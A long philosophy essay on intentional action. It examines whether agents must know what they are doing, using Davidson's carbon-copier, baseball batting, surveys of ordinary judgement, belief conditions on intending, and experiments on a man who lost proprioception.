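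Stout compares the case of the yellow wall with one of Davidson's, in which a man presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies without knowing whether he is succeeding. Shepherd and Carter (2022) note that many philosophers take Davidson's case to refute the knowledge condition. The two cases differ in whether the agent can respond to the effect while he acts, which matters for ballistic action. The painter can respond to the colour of the wall by looking at it, and he uses what he sees both to guide his brush and to know what he is doing. The man making copies can't respond to the bottom sheet while he writes. If the marks on it are too faint, he won't know that anything is wrong and won't press harder.

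The letter raises the same difficulty once it has dropped. If the woman's action is over by then, she was never doing anything without knowing it. But if she is still getting the letter to her friend while it sits in a van, she is doing something to which she is no longer sensitive. One could say she exercised the relevant sensitivity beforehand, when she checked the address and chose the right stamp. People do take such care over things they won't be able to correct, as an archer does before releasing the string. Her earlier care would also explain how she could know she was getting the letter there, provided the post was reliable. She would then depend on the postal workers for her knowledge just as the director depends on his crew.

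If the post is too unreliable for her to know this, the knowledge condition implies that she isn't getting the letter there intentionally, but not that she never intended it to arrive. Anscombe demands more knowledge of agents than most of her successors do, but she doesn't require them to perceive what they bring about. She explains practical knowledge by describing a man directing the construction of a building without ever seeing it or hearing how the work is going. He needs a superhuman imagination because he has to decide on each order without perceiving what the last one achieved. The woman has no further orders to give once she has posted her letter, so she needs only an ordinary imagination to intend its arrival.

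## Counterexamples to the knowledge condition

Anscombe's building director can know about a house he never sees only because his crew almost always follows his orders. Many people act intentionally without such assurance. In Davidson's example, a man making carbon copies presses hard on the top sheet of a stack so that his pen will mark the ten sheets beneath it. He can't see the copies while he writes, and he has little confidence that the marks are reaching the last one.

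In Davidson's example, a man intends to make ten legible copies but isn't confident that he is making them. Knowing something requires being confident of it, so he doesn't know that he is making ten copies. But if the marks are getting through to the last sheet, he is making ten copies, and Davidson says that he is "certainly doing it intentionally". So someone can do something intentionally without knowing that he is doing it.

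The ten copies are an effect that the man intends and doesn't perceive. Davidson's critics have mostly disputed the last two steps rather than this part of the story. Some deny that the man makes the copies intentionally. Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, denies that the man lacks knowledge and points out that Davidson never states the step from doubt to ignorance.

### One attempt or several

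Michael Thompson and Will Small reply that the force of Davidson's example depends on details he leaves out. Kirley (2022), who rejects their reply, explains it in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* with two versions of the story. In the first, the man uses carbon paper in the ordinary way. He writes on the top sheet, then checks the bottom one. If it is blank, he removes the finished copies and writes again on the smaller stack, repeating this until he has ten. During the first pass he may not know that the marks are reaching the bottom, but he still knows that he is making ten copies, because if he finds a blank sheet, he learns only that he hasn't finished.

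This defence relies on the difference between making ten copies and having made them. The man can be making ten copies even if he never finishes, just as a woman hit by a car halfway across the road was crossing it. On this view, the agent has to know that her action is under way, but need not know that it will succeed or that the present step is going well. Kneer objects that this doesn't work for every kind of action. A pedestrian who turns back halfway was crossing the street, but a swimmer who turns back after a few strokes was not crossing the Channel, and nobody is killing a fly unless the fly dies.

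In the second version, the man gets only one attempt. He is making ten copies only if the marks are getting through now, and he doesn't know whether they are. A father who writes a will to provide for his children is in a similar position, since he can't inspect the result after his death and start again. Thompson and Small accept that the man with one attempt lacks knowledge, but they deny that he makes the copies intentionally, even if all ten come out. Thompson compares him to someone buying a lottery ticket, and Small to an untrained runner attempting a four-minute mile. Like the lottery player, the man knows that he can succeed only if this one attempt is enough, and he doesn't know whether it will be.

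Kirley answers that Thompson and Small have confused surprising successes with flukes. Suppose someone picks a number from one to six, rolls a die, and wins unless her number comes up. She has five chances in six and shouldn't be surprised to win, but she doesn't win intentionally. Now suppose a dancer has mastered a difficult move in practice but is so anxious at the recital that she expects to get it wrong. If she gets it right, she may be surprised, but she has done it intentionally, because she used her knowledge of how to do it. The man with the carbon paper may be like the dancer. His ten copies would then be evidence of an ability he could use again on a similar stack.

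Kirley says that Thompson and Small tacitly assume that anyone who knows how to do something also knows that she knows how. The anxious dancer is a good reason to reject that assumption. But her case supports Davidson only if his carbon copier really has the ability to make ten legible copies. Davidson doesn't say how thick the stack is, and if it is far too thick for the man's pen, ten legible copies would be a fluke.

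### Achievements

Stathopoulos, in *Knowing Achievements*, thinks the example persuades people because of a general argument behind it. He calls something an achievement when a person counts as doing it only if she will end up having done it, such as winning a race, getting to the moon or outliving an enemy. A runner who finishes second was never winning, strictly speaking, even if she led for most of the race. Building a helicopter is not an achievement in this sense, because a woman can be building one that she never finishes. If making ten copies is an achievement, the man can know he is making them only if he knows he will succeed, and it seems that people can act intentionally without knowing they will succeed.

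One way to resist the argument is to deny that achievements are ever intentional. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle observed that running a race takes time, whereas winning one doesn't. If intentional actions take time and achievements don't, then a runner intentionally takes part in the race and may win, but she doesn't win intentionally. Similarly, the man intentionally writes hard on the stack and may produce ten copies, but he doesn't produce them intentionally.

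This saves the knowledge condition but has implausible consequences. By the same test, killing someone is an achievement, so Hamlet would not have intentionally killed the man behind the curtain. A woman who posts a letter could not intentionally get it to her friend, however carefully she addressed it and however reliable the post was. It is also hard to see why making ten copies should take no time.

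Stathopoulos's other suggestion is that anyone who intentionally achieves something knows that she will succeed. He sees nothing incoherent in intending to do something while believing that one will succeed. That seems right, but Davidson can accept that someone making copies could be confident of success. He needs only one man who doubts that he is succeeding and still makes the copies intentionally.

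### Confidence and reliability

Kneer accepts that Davidson's man makes the copies intentionally but argues that he also knows he is making them. An examinee who reliably gives the right answers may know them even if she feels unsure. Likewise, the man may know he is making ten copies if he believes it, however weakly, and can reliably make ten when he tries. Epistemologists call this position externalism because it allows something outside a person's awareness to justify her beliefs.

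Kneer compares four people. John and Donald each try to make ten copies, which is fairly easy. Sally and Mary each have a stack of 100 sheets and try to make exactly 57 copies, which is very hard. John and Sally are confident of success, but Donald and Mary aren't. If all four succeed, John and Donald do so intentionally, and Sally and Mary by luck. Confidence doesn't affect whether they act intentionally. Kneer thinks it doesn't affect whether they know what they are doing either, so that Donald knows he is making ten copies and Sally doesn't know she is making 57.

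The remaining problem is how a person can know she is doing something before it is settled whether she will succeed. Kneer takes his solution from the philosopher John MacFarlane, who holds that the truth of a claim about the future can depend on when someone assesses it. While a swimmer is in mid-Channel, it is neither true nor false that she will reach France. Once she is ashore, people can truly say that she was swimming across and, if she had good grounds for believing it, that she knew she was. But nobody could truly have said this while she was in the water, and on Anscombe's account agents know what they are doing while they do it.

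Kneer's reply to Davidson also assumes that people do things intentionally only if they can do them reliably. His four cases fit this assumption, but many difficult actions do not.

### A batter who usually fails

Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, find in baseball a case where success clearly comes from the agent's control, although he fails more often than not. The batter faces a ball thrown from about 60 feet away, often at 80 to 100 miles an hour. He gets a base hit if he strikes it into the field and reaches first base before the fielders can stop him. Shepherd and Carter first consider home runs, but even the two most frequent home-run hitters in major league history hit one only about every 11 or 12 official attempts, so a critic could call home runs lucky.

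Base hits are more common. In 2003 Albert Pujols of the St. Louis Cardinals batted .359, meaning he got a hit in about 36 per cent of his official attempts. The major league average that year was .263. Pujols had 212 hits in 157 games, and it is hard to believe that he got none of them intentionally. He did better than other players because of his strength, talent and years of practice, not because he was luckier.

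Suppose that Pujols swings, believes that he is getting a hit, and does get one. Shepherd and Carter say that he got the hit intentionally but didn't know during the swing that he was getting it, because his belief could easily have been false. Epistemologists call such a belief unsafe. A belief is safe if it is true in most nearby possible situations in which the person forms it in the same way. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock has a true belief that isn't safe, because she would have been wrong if she had looked a few minutes later. Similarly, Pujols's belief would have been false if a fielder had been standing a little further to the left.

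Most epistemologists think that knowledge requires safety or something like it. Intentional action also rules out some kinds of luck, but Shepherd and Carter argue that it tolerates much more failure in similar circumstances. Control reduces the role of luck in a success but doesn't eliminate it, and people who attempt difficult things usually depend partly on favorable conditions. Pujols still deserves credit for hitting this pitch if he misses the next one. But when we say that somebody knows something, we imply that the way she came to believe it can be trusted, and believing that one is getting a hit whenever one swings is not a good way to find out whether one is.

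The argument also draws on conditions for knowledge other than safety. On Ernest Sosa's theory, knowledge comes from a reliable competence for forming true beliefs, and Shepherd and Carter suggest that this competence must be right closer to 90 per cent of the time. On another theory, a person must be able to rule out the relevant ways of being wrong. A batter often can't do this even as he connects with the ball, because he can't tell whether it is going to a fielder. Shepherd and Carter allow that Pujols might sometimes know, if he spots a pitch early and knows exactly how to deal with it, but their argument needs only the hits he gets without knowing.

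Kneer's reply doesn't cover these hits. Either success has to be objectively likely, in which case Pujols's hits are lucky accidents, or it doesn't, in which case reliability can't guarantee knowledge wherever there is intentional action. Small's account has a similar difficulty. He requires an agent to know that her success would be no accident, and thinks that any failure would be due to some accident. But Pujols may swing exactly as he should and still fail without anything unusual happening. It doesn't help that his action is unfinished during the swing, because unlike the man with several attempts, who can rewrite his page, Pujols can't repeat the swing if the ball goes to a fielder.

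One could still object that nobody does anything intentionally at such odds. Shepherd and Carter themselves doubt that a professional golfer intentionally makes a hole-in-one, which happens about once in 3,000 attempts. They don't say where the limit lies between Pujols and the golfer, but their argument doesn't require an exact limit. It does require that people can do something intentionally when they would often fail, and everyday examples seem to support this, such as their case of a cook who means to crack an egg without letting any of it run down the side of the bowl, and often fails.

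Schwenkler reached a similar conclusion in his 2019 guide to Anscombe's book. He accepted that a person's ability may be reliable enough for her to do something intentionally but not for her to know that she is doing it. He thought such situations were "decidedly unusual", but the cook's situation is an ordinary one.

### Cleaning the floors of the Underworld

Juan Piñeros Glasscock has an argument against the knowledge condition that doesn't depend on intuitions about copiers or batters. Pavese (2022) sets it out step by step in *Practical Knowledge First*. Hades orders Sisyphus to mop the floors of the Underworld with water from the river Acheron. The water is clean at noon but gets steadily dirtier, and by midnight it is much filthier than the floors. Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors at noon, but by midnight, though he may still be mopping, he is only making them dirtier.

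The argument uses a principle called margin for error. If someone knows that she is in a certain condition, she is also in that condition in all cases that differ only very slightly from her own. Piñeros Glasscock applies this principle to a version of the knowledge condition on which anyone who does something intentionally knows that she is doing it intentionally. Since Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors at noon, he knows that he is. By the margin-for-error principle, he is still intentionally cleaning them a second later. By the knowledge condition, he knows that too, so he is also doing it a second after that. Repeating these two steps leads to the false conclusion that he is intentionally cleaning the floors at midnight.

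Bob Beddor and Pavese reply that an agent has to know only that she is doing something, not that she is doing it intentionally. At noon Sisyphus knows that he is cleaning the floors, so he must still be cleaning them a second later. But it doesn't follow that he is then cleaning them intentionally, so we can't apply the knowledge condition again at that moment.

Pavese has other reasons for preferring this version. A dog can intentionally look for a bone without having the concept of an intentional action. In another case, a basketball player, Mary, knows that a fan has implanted a device in her head that will take over her movements if she is about to miss. She wouldn't feel any difference if it did. Mary shoots, and the device never comes on. She intentionally takes a shot and knows that she is taking one, but she doesn't know that she is taking it intentionally.

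The reply implies that Sisyphus stops cleaning the floors intentionally before he stops cleaning them. At the last second when he is cleaning them intentionally, he knows that he is cleaning them, so he must still be cleaning them a second later. This is believable, because by evening he has lost most of his confidence and may be mopping in mere hope, or to defy Hades. But it would be impossible if people could clean only intentionally. Anscombe thought that some actions can be done only intentionally, and Piñeros Glasscock's argument would work again for those actions. Beddor and Pavese deny that there are any such actions.

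Their reply removes the paradox but doesn't resolve the batter case, since it still requires Pujols to know he is getting a hit. *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control* also rejects their revised condition, along with a variant that requires know-how instead of knowledge of a fact. It holds that control can rule out the wrong sort of luck without requiring either kind of knowledge.

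### Surveys of ordinary judgement

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what it seems natural to say, and some have tested these intuitions on people without philosophical training. *Intentional Action Without Knowledge* (Vekony, Mele and Rose, 2020) reports two online studies, each with 250 adults. In the first, participants read one of five stories about a skilled shot. In one story, Andy, who makes 92 per cent of his free throws, takes a shot in a gym. Just as the ball leaves his hands, lightning cuts the power, and thunder drowns out every other sound. The ball goes in, but he can't see or hear it.

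Participants then rated their agreement with three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Across the five stories, ratings averaged 5.06 for the statement that the agent acted intentionally, 2.38 for the statement that he knew what he was doing, and 2.20 for the statement that he was aware of it. In a story about miniature golf, the rating for acting intentionally averaged 4.40, which was not reliably above the midpoint of 4.

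The second study tested habitual actions. Suzy locks her front door while thinking about her day, doesn't notice that she has done so, and walks back from her car to check. Across five such stories, the average ratings were 4.88 for acting intentionally, 3.32 for knowing and 3.05 for being aware. Some participants may not have accepted that Suzy was unaware of what she was doing, so Vekony and colleagues also looked separately at the 133 who denied that she knew or was aware of it. Their average rating for acting intentionally was still 4.38, slightly above the midpoint.

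Vekony and colleagues avoided stories about good or bad results because moral disapproval can affect people's answers. They describe an earlier study by Alessandro Lanteri, in which a chief executive launches a product without knowing or caring how it will affect the environment. When the product did harm, 58 per cent of respondents said he had harmed the environment intentionally. When it helped, only 7 per cent said he had helped intentionally. But Lanteri didn't ask what the respondents thought the executive knew.

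The free-throw results slightly favour Davidson. The story says that Andy is "completely unaware" of whether he sank the shot, so participants who denied that he was aware may have been repeating what they had read. The statements about knowledge and awareness concern the time when Andy "was sinking" the shot, whereas the statement about intention says that he "intentionally sank" it. By the time participants could say that he had sunk it, they knew that it had gone in. Suzy's case is harder to explain away, though Pavese suggests requiring only that an agent be in a position to know what she is doing. Suzy would meet this requirement, because if she had formed the belief that she was locking her door, she would have known it.

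FSU's *Graduate students Renee Rushing and Romy Vekony publish article in Analysis* summarises a study in which participants were willing to say that an agent had intentionally performed an action that never occurred. Rushing and Vekony conclude that asking people directly whether someone acted intentionally is probably unreliable. If so, high ratings for "Andy intentionally sank the shot" may partly reflect the participants' belief that he was trying to sink it.

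Kneer mentions preliminary results that point the other way, in which people's judgements about knowledge followed an agent's objective chance of success and not the agent's confidence. If that holds up, ordinary people would agree with Kneer that Donald knows he is making ten copies. But the results appear only in a footnote, without the number of participants, the stories or any percentages, so they carry less weight than Vekony's. They also concern agents who doubt themselves, so they wouldn't show that people think Pujols knows he is getting a hit.

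### Weaker versions of the condition

If Pujols gets some of his hits intentionally, the knowledge condition is false as Anscombe stated it. Davidson kept a weaker condition, on which an agent must know what he is doing under at least one description. The man with the carbon paper knows he is writing, and Pujols knows he is swinging a bat. Shepherd and Carter leave open the possibility that this weaker condition is true, but they think habits and very fast skilled reactions might also be counterexamples to it.

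Pavese is more specific about how the agent's knowledge must relate to her aim. To do something intentionally, the agent must know that she is doing something in order to do it. The man knows that he is pressing hard in order to make ten copies, whether or not he is making them, and Pujols knows that he is swinging in order to get a hit. Pavese adds that a batter can know that he is hitting the ball in order to send it out of the field. This seems to credit him with too much knowledge, since during the swing he may have no better idea of whether he is hitting the ball than of where it will land. But he still meets Pavese's condition if he knows that he is swinging in order to send the ball out of the field.

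The condition is harder to apply to basic actions, because an agent doesn't do them by doing anything else. Pavese suggests that a basic action is its own means, so that someone lifts her finger in order to lift her finger. To avoid making this trivial, she says that the agent must think of the movement in a practical way that enables her to make it at will. The condition then applies to every intentional action, but the reference to means adds little to it when the action is basic.

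Pavese had proposed that an agent only needs to know that she is likely enough to succeed. An archer might know this even on a day when a gust of wind could easily have spoiled the shot. Shepherd and Carter reply with two basketball players. One is pessimistic and thinks she has a 25 per cent chance of scoring when she really has 50. The other is overconfident and believes that every shot is going in, though he makes about 35 per cent of them. Both are wrong about their chances, yet both sometimes score intentionally.

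Another option is to say that people normally know what they are doing intentionally, just as cats normally have tails. A tailless cat doesn't refute the claim about cats. Schwenkler defends a view like this, in which acting without knowledge always calls for a special explanation. Piñeros Glasscock suggests, without fully endorsing it, that the will's function is to produce such knowledge, so acting intentionally without it is defective. But it would be odd to call Pujols's best swing defective, and the difficulty of hitting a baseball is hardly a special circumstance for a batter.

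Pavese's means-and-ends condition is therefore the most promising of these, at least if it requires only that agents be in a position to have the knowledge. But it drops Anscombe's claim that the agent knows what happens. The man knows about his pen and his purpose but not about the tenth copy. A lottery player also knows that he is buying a ticket in order to win, but if his number comes up, he doesn't win intentionally. The difference between him and a skilled copier must therefore lie in what they can do. Likewise, the woman at the postbox knows that she is dropping a letter through the slot in order to get it to her friend. If it arrives, whether she got it there intentionally depends on whether it arrived because of her care and a dependable post, not on whether she knew it would arrive.

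## What an agent must believe in order to intend an effect

Philosophers disagree about what state of mind the woman at the postbox must have been in when she posted her letter to have intended it to arrive. Some say she must have believed that it would arrive. Others require only that she had some degree of confidence that it would, or only that she didn't believe it would fail to arrive. A few require no belief about whether it would arrive.

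These views agree when the post is reliable, so suppose that during a war only about one letter in three gets through. The woman posts her letter because she wants her friend to have the news, though she thinks it probably won't arrive. Three other cases also help to distinguish the views. The father in Davidson's example writes a will for his children. A man buys a lottery ticket hoping to win. A patient who is convinced that her hand is paralysed tries to clench it because her doctor asks her to.

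### Believing that one will succeed

Paul Grice, Gilbert Harman and David Velleman hold that anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it. Grice noticed that it sounds odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not." If intending includes believing, this sounds odd because the speaker half withdraws what she has just implied. Anscombe also observed that people ordinarily express an intention for the future by saying "I am going to" do something. Schwenkler and Berislav Marušić add that someone who says she is going to be at a conference expresses both an intention to be there and a belief that she will be. They take this as evidence that the intention and the belief are the same thing.

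A better argument comes from planning. *The Limits of Partial Doxasticism* (Alonso 2020) describes someone who intends to visit New York next weekend. He plans a walk in Central Park on Saturday morning and dinner with a friend that evening, and the friend puts off his Sunday morning run until the afternoon. Both make these plans on the assumption that the visit will take place. If intending to go includes believing that one will go, the traveller is guaranteed to have the belief on which his other plans rest. Otherwise he might lack it. *Velleman on Intention* (Holton 2009) raises this difficulty for Michael Bratman, who treats intentions as plans and denies that they must include a belief in success.

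Bratman denies that people must believe they will do what they intend, because they often seem to intend things without being sure of them, as Davidson's carbon copier does. He imagines someone who is fully committed to rescuing another person but knows how hard it will be, and has no opinion about whether she will succeed. Harman and Velleman can reply that she intends only to try. By the same reasoning, the woman in wartime intends only to try to get her news to her friend. But then she has done everything she intended once she posts the letter, even if it is lost, which seems wrong. The reply also fails for a man in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention who intends to post some bills on his way to work. He knows that he is forgetful, so he may not believe that he will even try.

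It is also hard to say what entitles a person to the belief. People don't decide to write a letter by collecting evidence that they will write it. Grice thought that if deciding meant just adopting such a belief, it would be "a case of licensed wishful thinking". In his view, people infer what they will do from what they have willed and what they know about their abilities. Velleman instead treats an intention as an expectation that helps to make itself true, because people want to understand what they are doing and so tend to do what they expect. Bratman objects that, on this view, someone who expects to mispronounce a word should feel moved to mispronounce it. Velleman's proposal is also less helpful for remote effects. The woman's expectation may lead her to post the letter, but it can't affect whether the letter gets across a border. To believe that it will, she needs ordinary evidence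 about the post, and in wartime that evidence suggests it won't.

The father, however, can meet even this demanding condition, although he can never perceive the effect he intends. If he has a competent lawyer and the courts are honest, he can believe on good evidence that his children will inherit.

### Some degree of confidence

Kieran Setiya and the British philosopher David Pears accept that intending involves belief but think a partial belief is enough. Setiya requires that a person who intends to do something be at least more confident that she will do it than she would otherwise be. Pears requires that she believe her intention gives her some probability of doing it. The woman in wartime meets both conditions, because she knows her friend has a one-in-three chance of getting the news if she posts the letter and none if she doesn't.

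Pears requires only that people's confidence in success be above zero. He points out that they can intend to climb Mount Everest while thinking it extremely difficult. Alonso points out that raising the threshold to more than a half would bring back the original problem, since Bratman's rescuer has no opinion about her success and may be less than half confident of it.

But a low threshold weakens the argument from planning. A traveller who thinks he has a one in ten chance of reaching New York shouldn't arrange a dinner there on that basis. Alonso concludes that Setiya and Pears avoid the counterexamples by giving up part of what made the belief condition attractive. He also thinks Bratman's side can explain planning in another way, because people can rely on succeeding without believing they will. For example, the woman might be unsure that her letter inviting her friend will arrive, but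 still rely on it and keep a room free for the visit. If he is right, the argument from planning doesn't show that intending requires any degree of belief.

The man who buys a lottery ticket knows that he is raising his chance of winning from zero to perhaps one in ten million. He therefore meets both conditions, yet it sounds strange to say that he intends to win. Setiya and Pears can answer that they have given only necessary conditions for intending, and that the man lacks something else it requires. But in that case, a small degree of confidence doesn't distinguish intending from hoping.

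Holton (2014), in *Intention as a Model for Belief*, doubts more generally that people have degrees of confidence as philosophers standardly understand them. He suggests that beliefs are stable all-or-nothing states that, like intentions, allow people with limited minds to plan without endlessly recalculating.

### Partial belief and partial intention

Holton had earlier defined partial belief without using numbers. Someone fully believes that it will rain if she takes rain, but not dry weather, as a live possibility. If she takes both as live possibilities, she partially believes it. Holton held that intending to do something requires at most a partial belief that one will do it. He also argued that there are partial intentions. On his definition, an intention is partial if its purpose is to achieve some end and the agent has one or more alternative intentions for achieving the same end.

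In *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, Archer describes Holton's example of a cyclist who will lose his library borrowing rights unless he returns or renews his overdue books today. He plans to drop them off on his way home from a seminar, but knows he may be too absorbed in the discussion to remember. His back-up plan is to renew them online, but he needs his laptop and a password he has left at home. So he packs the books and the laptop.

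This seems sensible, but it is hard to say what he intends. If he fully intends to return the books and fully intends to renew them, his intentions are inconsistent, because he can't do both. If he has a single intention, to return or renew them, he could carry it out with only the books in his bag, so it doesn't explain why he should also pack the laptop. Holton answers that the cyclist partially intends to return the books and partially intends to renew them. He can have both partial intentions without being irrational, just as a person can partially believe that it will rain and partially believe that it won't.

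Archer objects that Holton describes the kind of case a theory of partial intention should explain, but does not say what a partial intention is. The comparison with belief is also doubtful. Someone unsure of getting a promotion may have only one attitude, less than full confidence that she will get it, and may never have thought about not getting it.

Ordinary intentions may be enough if we describe them carefully. Ginet, reviewing Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, suggests that the cyclist intends to return the books if he remembers on the way home, and to renew them if he doesn't. Archer rejects a similar proposal, on which the cyclist intends to return the books, and to renew them if he hasn't returned them. Returning the books would satisfy both of these intentions, so he would have no reason to pack the laptop. Ginet's version seems to avoid this objection, because the cyclist can't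 settle in advance whether he will remember and so has to prepare for both possibilities.

Holton's definition also makes an intention partial because of the agent's back-up plans, not her doubts. The woman in wartime has a full intention if she sends one letter, however much she doubts that it will arrive. If she sends a second copy by another route, her intention to get the news to her friend by the first route becomes partial, even though she is now more confident that the news will arrive. The man with one lottery ticket partially believes that he will win, but he has no alternative plan, so he has no corresponding partial intention.

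### Not believing that one will fail

Bratman doesn't require his rescuer to have any confidence that she will succeed, but he thinks she would be irrational to intend the rescue while believing she would fail. People fill in the details of their plans over time and fit other plans around them, and they can't do this coherently if they plan to do something they believe they won't do. Since this is a requirement of rationality, it leaves open whether someone could irrationally intend what she believes she won't do. Davidson went further in one respect, holding that a person can't intend to do something she believes is impossible.

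The woman in wartime satisfies Bratman's requirement because she doesn't believe that her letter will go astray, though she thinks that more likely than not. The father satisfies it too, and the man with the lottery ticket may. People can think they are overwhelmingly likely to lose without treating the matter as settled, which is why they check the numbers. If he buys the ticket in order to win, winning is an effect he acts to bring about, and in that sense he intends it.

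It still sounds too strong to say that he intends to win, perhaps because the phrase normally suggests that a person is counting on the result, and he isn't. A colleague who is certain he will lose may buy a ticket for the pleasure of imagining what he would do with the money. The colleague intends to enjoy a daydream, and his plan doesn't include winning.

### Two linked video games

Bratman holds that someone can aim at an effect without intending it. In his best-known example, a man plays two video games at once, using a different hand for each to guide a missile towards a target. There is a prize for hitting either target, but he knows that the machines make it impossible to hit both. Hitting one target ends both games, and if he is about to hit both at the same moment, the machines shut down before he hits either. He decides that he has a better chance of the prize if he goes for both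 targets, and he hits the one on the left.

The player hit the target on the left intentionally, since he wanted to hit it, tried to, and succeeded through skill. According to what Bratman calls the Simple View, anyone who does something intentionally intends to do it. If so, the player intended to hit that target. He was trying just as hard to hit the one on the right, so he must have intended that as well. But he knew that he couldn't hit both, so his intentions would have been inconsistent with his beliefs, and he would have been irrational. Since the way he plays isn't irrational, Bratman rejects the Simple View and concludes that the player didn't intend to hit either target. He intended only to try for each, and a "guiding desire" to hit it controlled his movements.

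Hugh McCann objects that Bratman now has too many states that resemble intentions. It is also awkward to say that the man moved his left hand with the intention of hitting the left target but didn't intend to hit it. One could instead say that he intended to hit both, and that it is sometimes reasonable to have inconsistent intentions. Holton would say that he partially intended each hit. Ginet attributes a single full intention to the man, and illustrates this with double doors that open only one way. Someone who doesn't know which way may push one door while pulling the other, intending to do both and to open the doors by one means or the other.

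These writers disagree about what to call the player's attitude, but they can agree on how he plays. He watches the left target and steers the left missile towards it, and he would do neither if he didn't want to hit it. Each hit is therefore an intended effect in the same sense as the letter's arrival. Bratman uses "intend" more narrowly, for a commitment that a person can base further plans on. The player has no such commitment to hitting the left target, and he would be foolish to promise to hit it.

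The example therefore suggests that aiming at an effect requires less than planning on it. The woman in wartime can aim at her letter's arrival without planning on it, and she can do the same with a second copy sent by another route. It also matters that the player knows he won't hit both targets but doesn't believe he will miss any particular one.

### Attempting what one believes impossible

Irving Thalberg discussed intending the impossible in the 1960s, and Kirk Ludwig later argued that people can intend to do things they believe they have no chance of doing. A patient who wrongly thinks her hand is paralysed seems to be an example. Suppose she tries to clench her fist and it closes. She has clenched it, apparently not by accident. If she did so intentionally, it is natural to say that she intended to, although she was sure she would fail.

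One could reply that she intended only to do as the doctor asked, or to show him that her hand was useless. Her fist closing would then surprise her and be no part of her purpose. But Ludwig's supporters can point out that she made the same effort as anyone else who means to clench a fist. That is a reasonable answer for a basic action, which doesn't require her to choose a means.

An effect beyond the body is different. Suppose the woman with the letter learns that the censors are burning all foreign mail. If she thinks they might miss an envelope, she can post hers in order to reach her friend. If she has no doubt that they will burn it, she can still post it as a protest, or because writing to her friend comforts her. But it is hard to see how she could be posting it in order to get the news to her friend, because she no longer sees posting it as a way to do that.

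So even if Ludwig is right about the patient, an agent seems unable to intend a remote effect if she has a settled belief that she will fail to bring it about. Her belief is settled if she treats the question as closed when she decides what to do. She can think failure likely, or be willing to bet on it, without having a settled belief.

### Plans for effects one will never learn of

The cases suggest that someone who intends a remote effect needs a conception of the effect and a plan in which her action is a means to it, and must not have a settled belief that the plan will fail. The conception needn't be detailed. The father can intend his will to provide for grandchildren who don't yet exist and whose names and number he can't guess. The woman intends the letter's arrival but at most foresees the extra weight in the mailbag, because only the arrival is something she plans to bring about.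 Her plan needn't include every step, so she can leave the route to the postal workers.

None of this requires her to perceive the effect, either at the time or later. But there is still a case for connecting intention with perception, based on what intentions are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention discusses a view on which an intention is a representation that guides and controls what it represents. Bratman similarly emphasises that intentions control conduct and that people adapt their plans as circumstances change. A person who will never learn how things turned out can't adapt her plan to the outcome. If the woman expects a reply and hears nothing for two months, her intention to get the news to her friend can lead her to write again. Her intention can't guide her in this way if she knows that no reply can ever reach her.

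A father who writes a will can revise it while he lives if a child falls ill or the law changes, but he can't respond to a dispute that breaks out after his funeral. His intention therefore guides what happens less than it would if he could supervise the inheritance himself.

This is a good reason to think that intentions can guide people to different degrees, but not that the father has no intention. Before he signs, his intention affects which lawyer he chooses, how he words the will and how many witnesses he calls. He may even name a second executor, because he won't be there to replace the first. The argument also doesn't require perception. The woman could decide whether to write again based on a message from her friend's neighbour, without seeing the letter arrive.

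## How much can be controlled without feedback

Feedback is information about an action's results that reaches the agent in time to change what she does next. A message from the neighbour is feedback if it comes while the woman can still write again. An agent acts in a closed loop when she has feedback and in an open loop when she doesn't. The woman is in a closed loop until she lets go of the envelope, and then in an open loop until somebody tells her what happened.

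A person can get feedback about an effect without perceiving it, as the neighbour's message shows. Someone who perceives an effect but can't act on what he sees gets no feedback from it. A father who writes a will intends an effect about which he will get no feedback. How much of such an effect anyone can control is a further, partly empirical question.

### People who cannot feel their limbs

Most people can tell where their arms and legs are with their eyes shut. Some illnesses destroy this sense but leave the muscles working, so a patient who shuts his eyes gets very little information even about his own basic actions. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James describes one such patient, whose case the French physician Landry published in 1855. With his eyes open, the man easily touched his thumb to each of his fingers. With his eyes closed, he still made the movement, but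 his thumb met the finger only by chance, as did his hands when he tried to bring them together. He couldn't tell whether he had moved a limb a long way, a little or not at all. If Landry held the limb still, the man didn't notice and supposed it had moved as he intended.

James concluded that people need sensations to guide any series of movements, because they have to know where they are in the series before they can choose what to do next. He also described a patient of the physician Strümpell, a boy who could sense only through his right eye and left ear. Blindfolded, the boy could raise his arm on request. After a minute or two it began to tremble and sink, but he still insisted that he could keep it up.

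James gives no measurements, and his cases varied a good deal. Some patients couldn't move a numb limb at all with their eyes shut, while others wrote whole sentences with a numb hand. James thought the patients who wrote had not really lost sensation, and that a part of the mind cut off from their consciousness was guiding the hand. If so, their cases don't show what a person can do without sensory information, because they were still receiving it.

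### Ian Waterman's wrist

The loss is much better established in Ian Waterman, an Englishman who caught a viral infection at 19 that destroyed the large nerve fibres carrying touch and position sense from below his neck. The nerves that drive his muscles were unharmed, yet at first he couldn't move in any controlled way, according to *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference*. Over several years he taught himself to move again by watching his limbs and planning each action. He has to think even about sitting, and a head cold can send him to bed. *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements* reports that a woman with a similar illness, whom researchers call GL, never regained the ability to walk unaided. *The importance of visual control and biomechanics* notes that Waterman can still feel temperature and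 muscle fatigue, which give him slight clues to where his limbs are.

In *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man*, Miall, Haggard and Cole (2017) tested what Waterman could do with a wrist he could neither see nor feel. They strapped his left forearm into a support beneath a board and gave him a lightweight handle to turn from side to side. In one experiment, the experimenter slowly moved the handle to a random position, and Waterman confirmed that he didn't know where it was. He then tried to bring it to a small light 25 degrees to one side of the centre, and said when he thought he had got there. Over 10 to 15 attempts at each of two targets, he missed by 5.14 degrees on average. People with normal sensation had missed by 4.8 degrees in a very similar task.

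On this evidence Waterman could control something he didn't perceive, from a starting point he didn't know. The recordings show that on many attempts his wrist went towards the centre before going to the target, which suggests how he did it. If he could get his wrist to a known place from any starting point, he then needed only a movement of the right size. The next day Miall and colleagues told him to make a single movement directly to the target. His average error rose to 8.58 degrees, and his errors were nearly three times as variable. The comparison isn't exact, because the targets were in different places and he often failed to follow the instruction, but the result fits the idea that he relied on moving towards the centre first.

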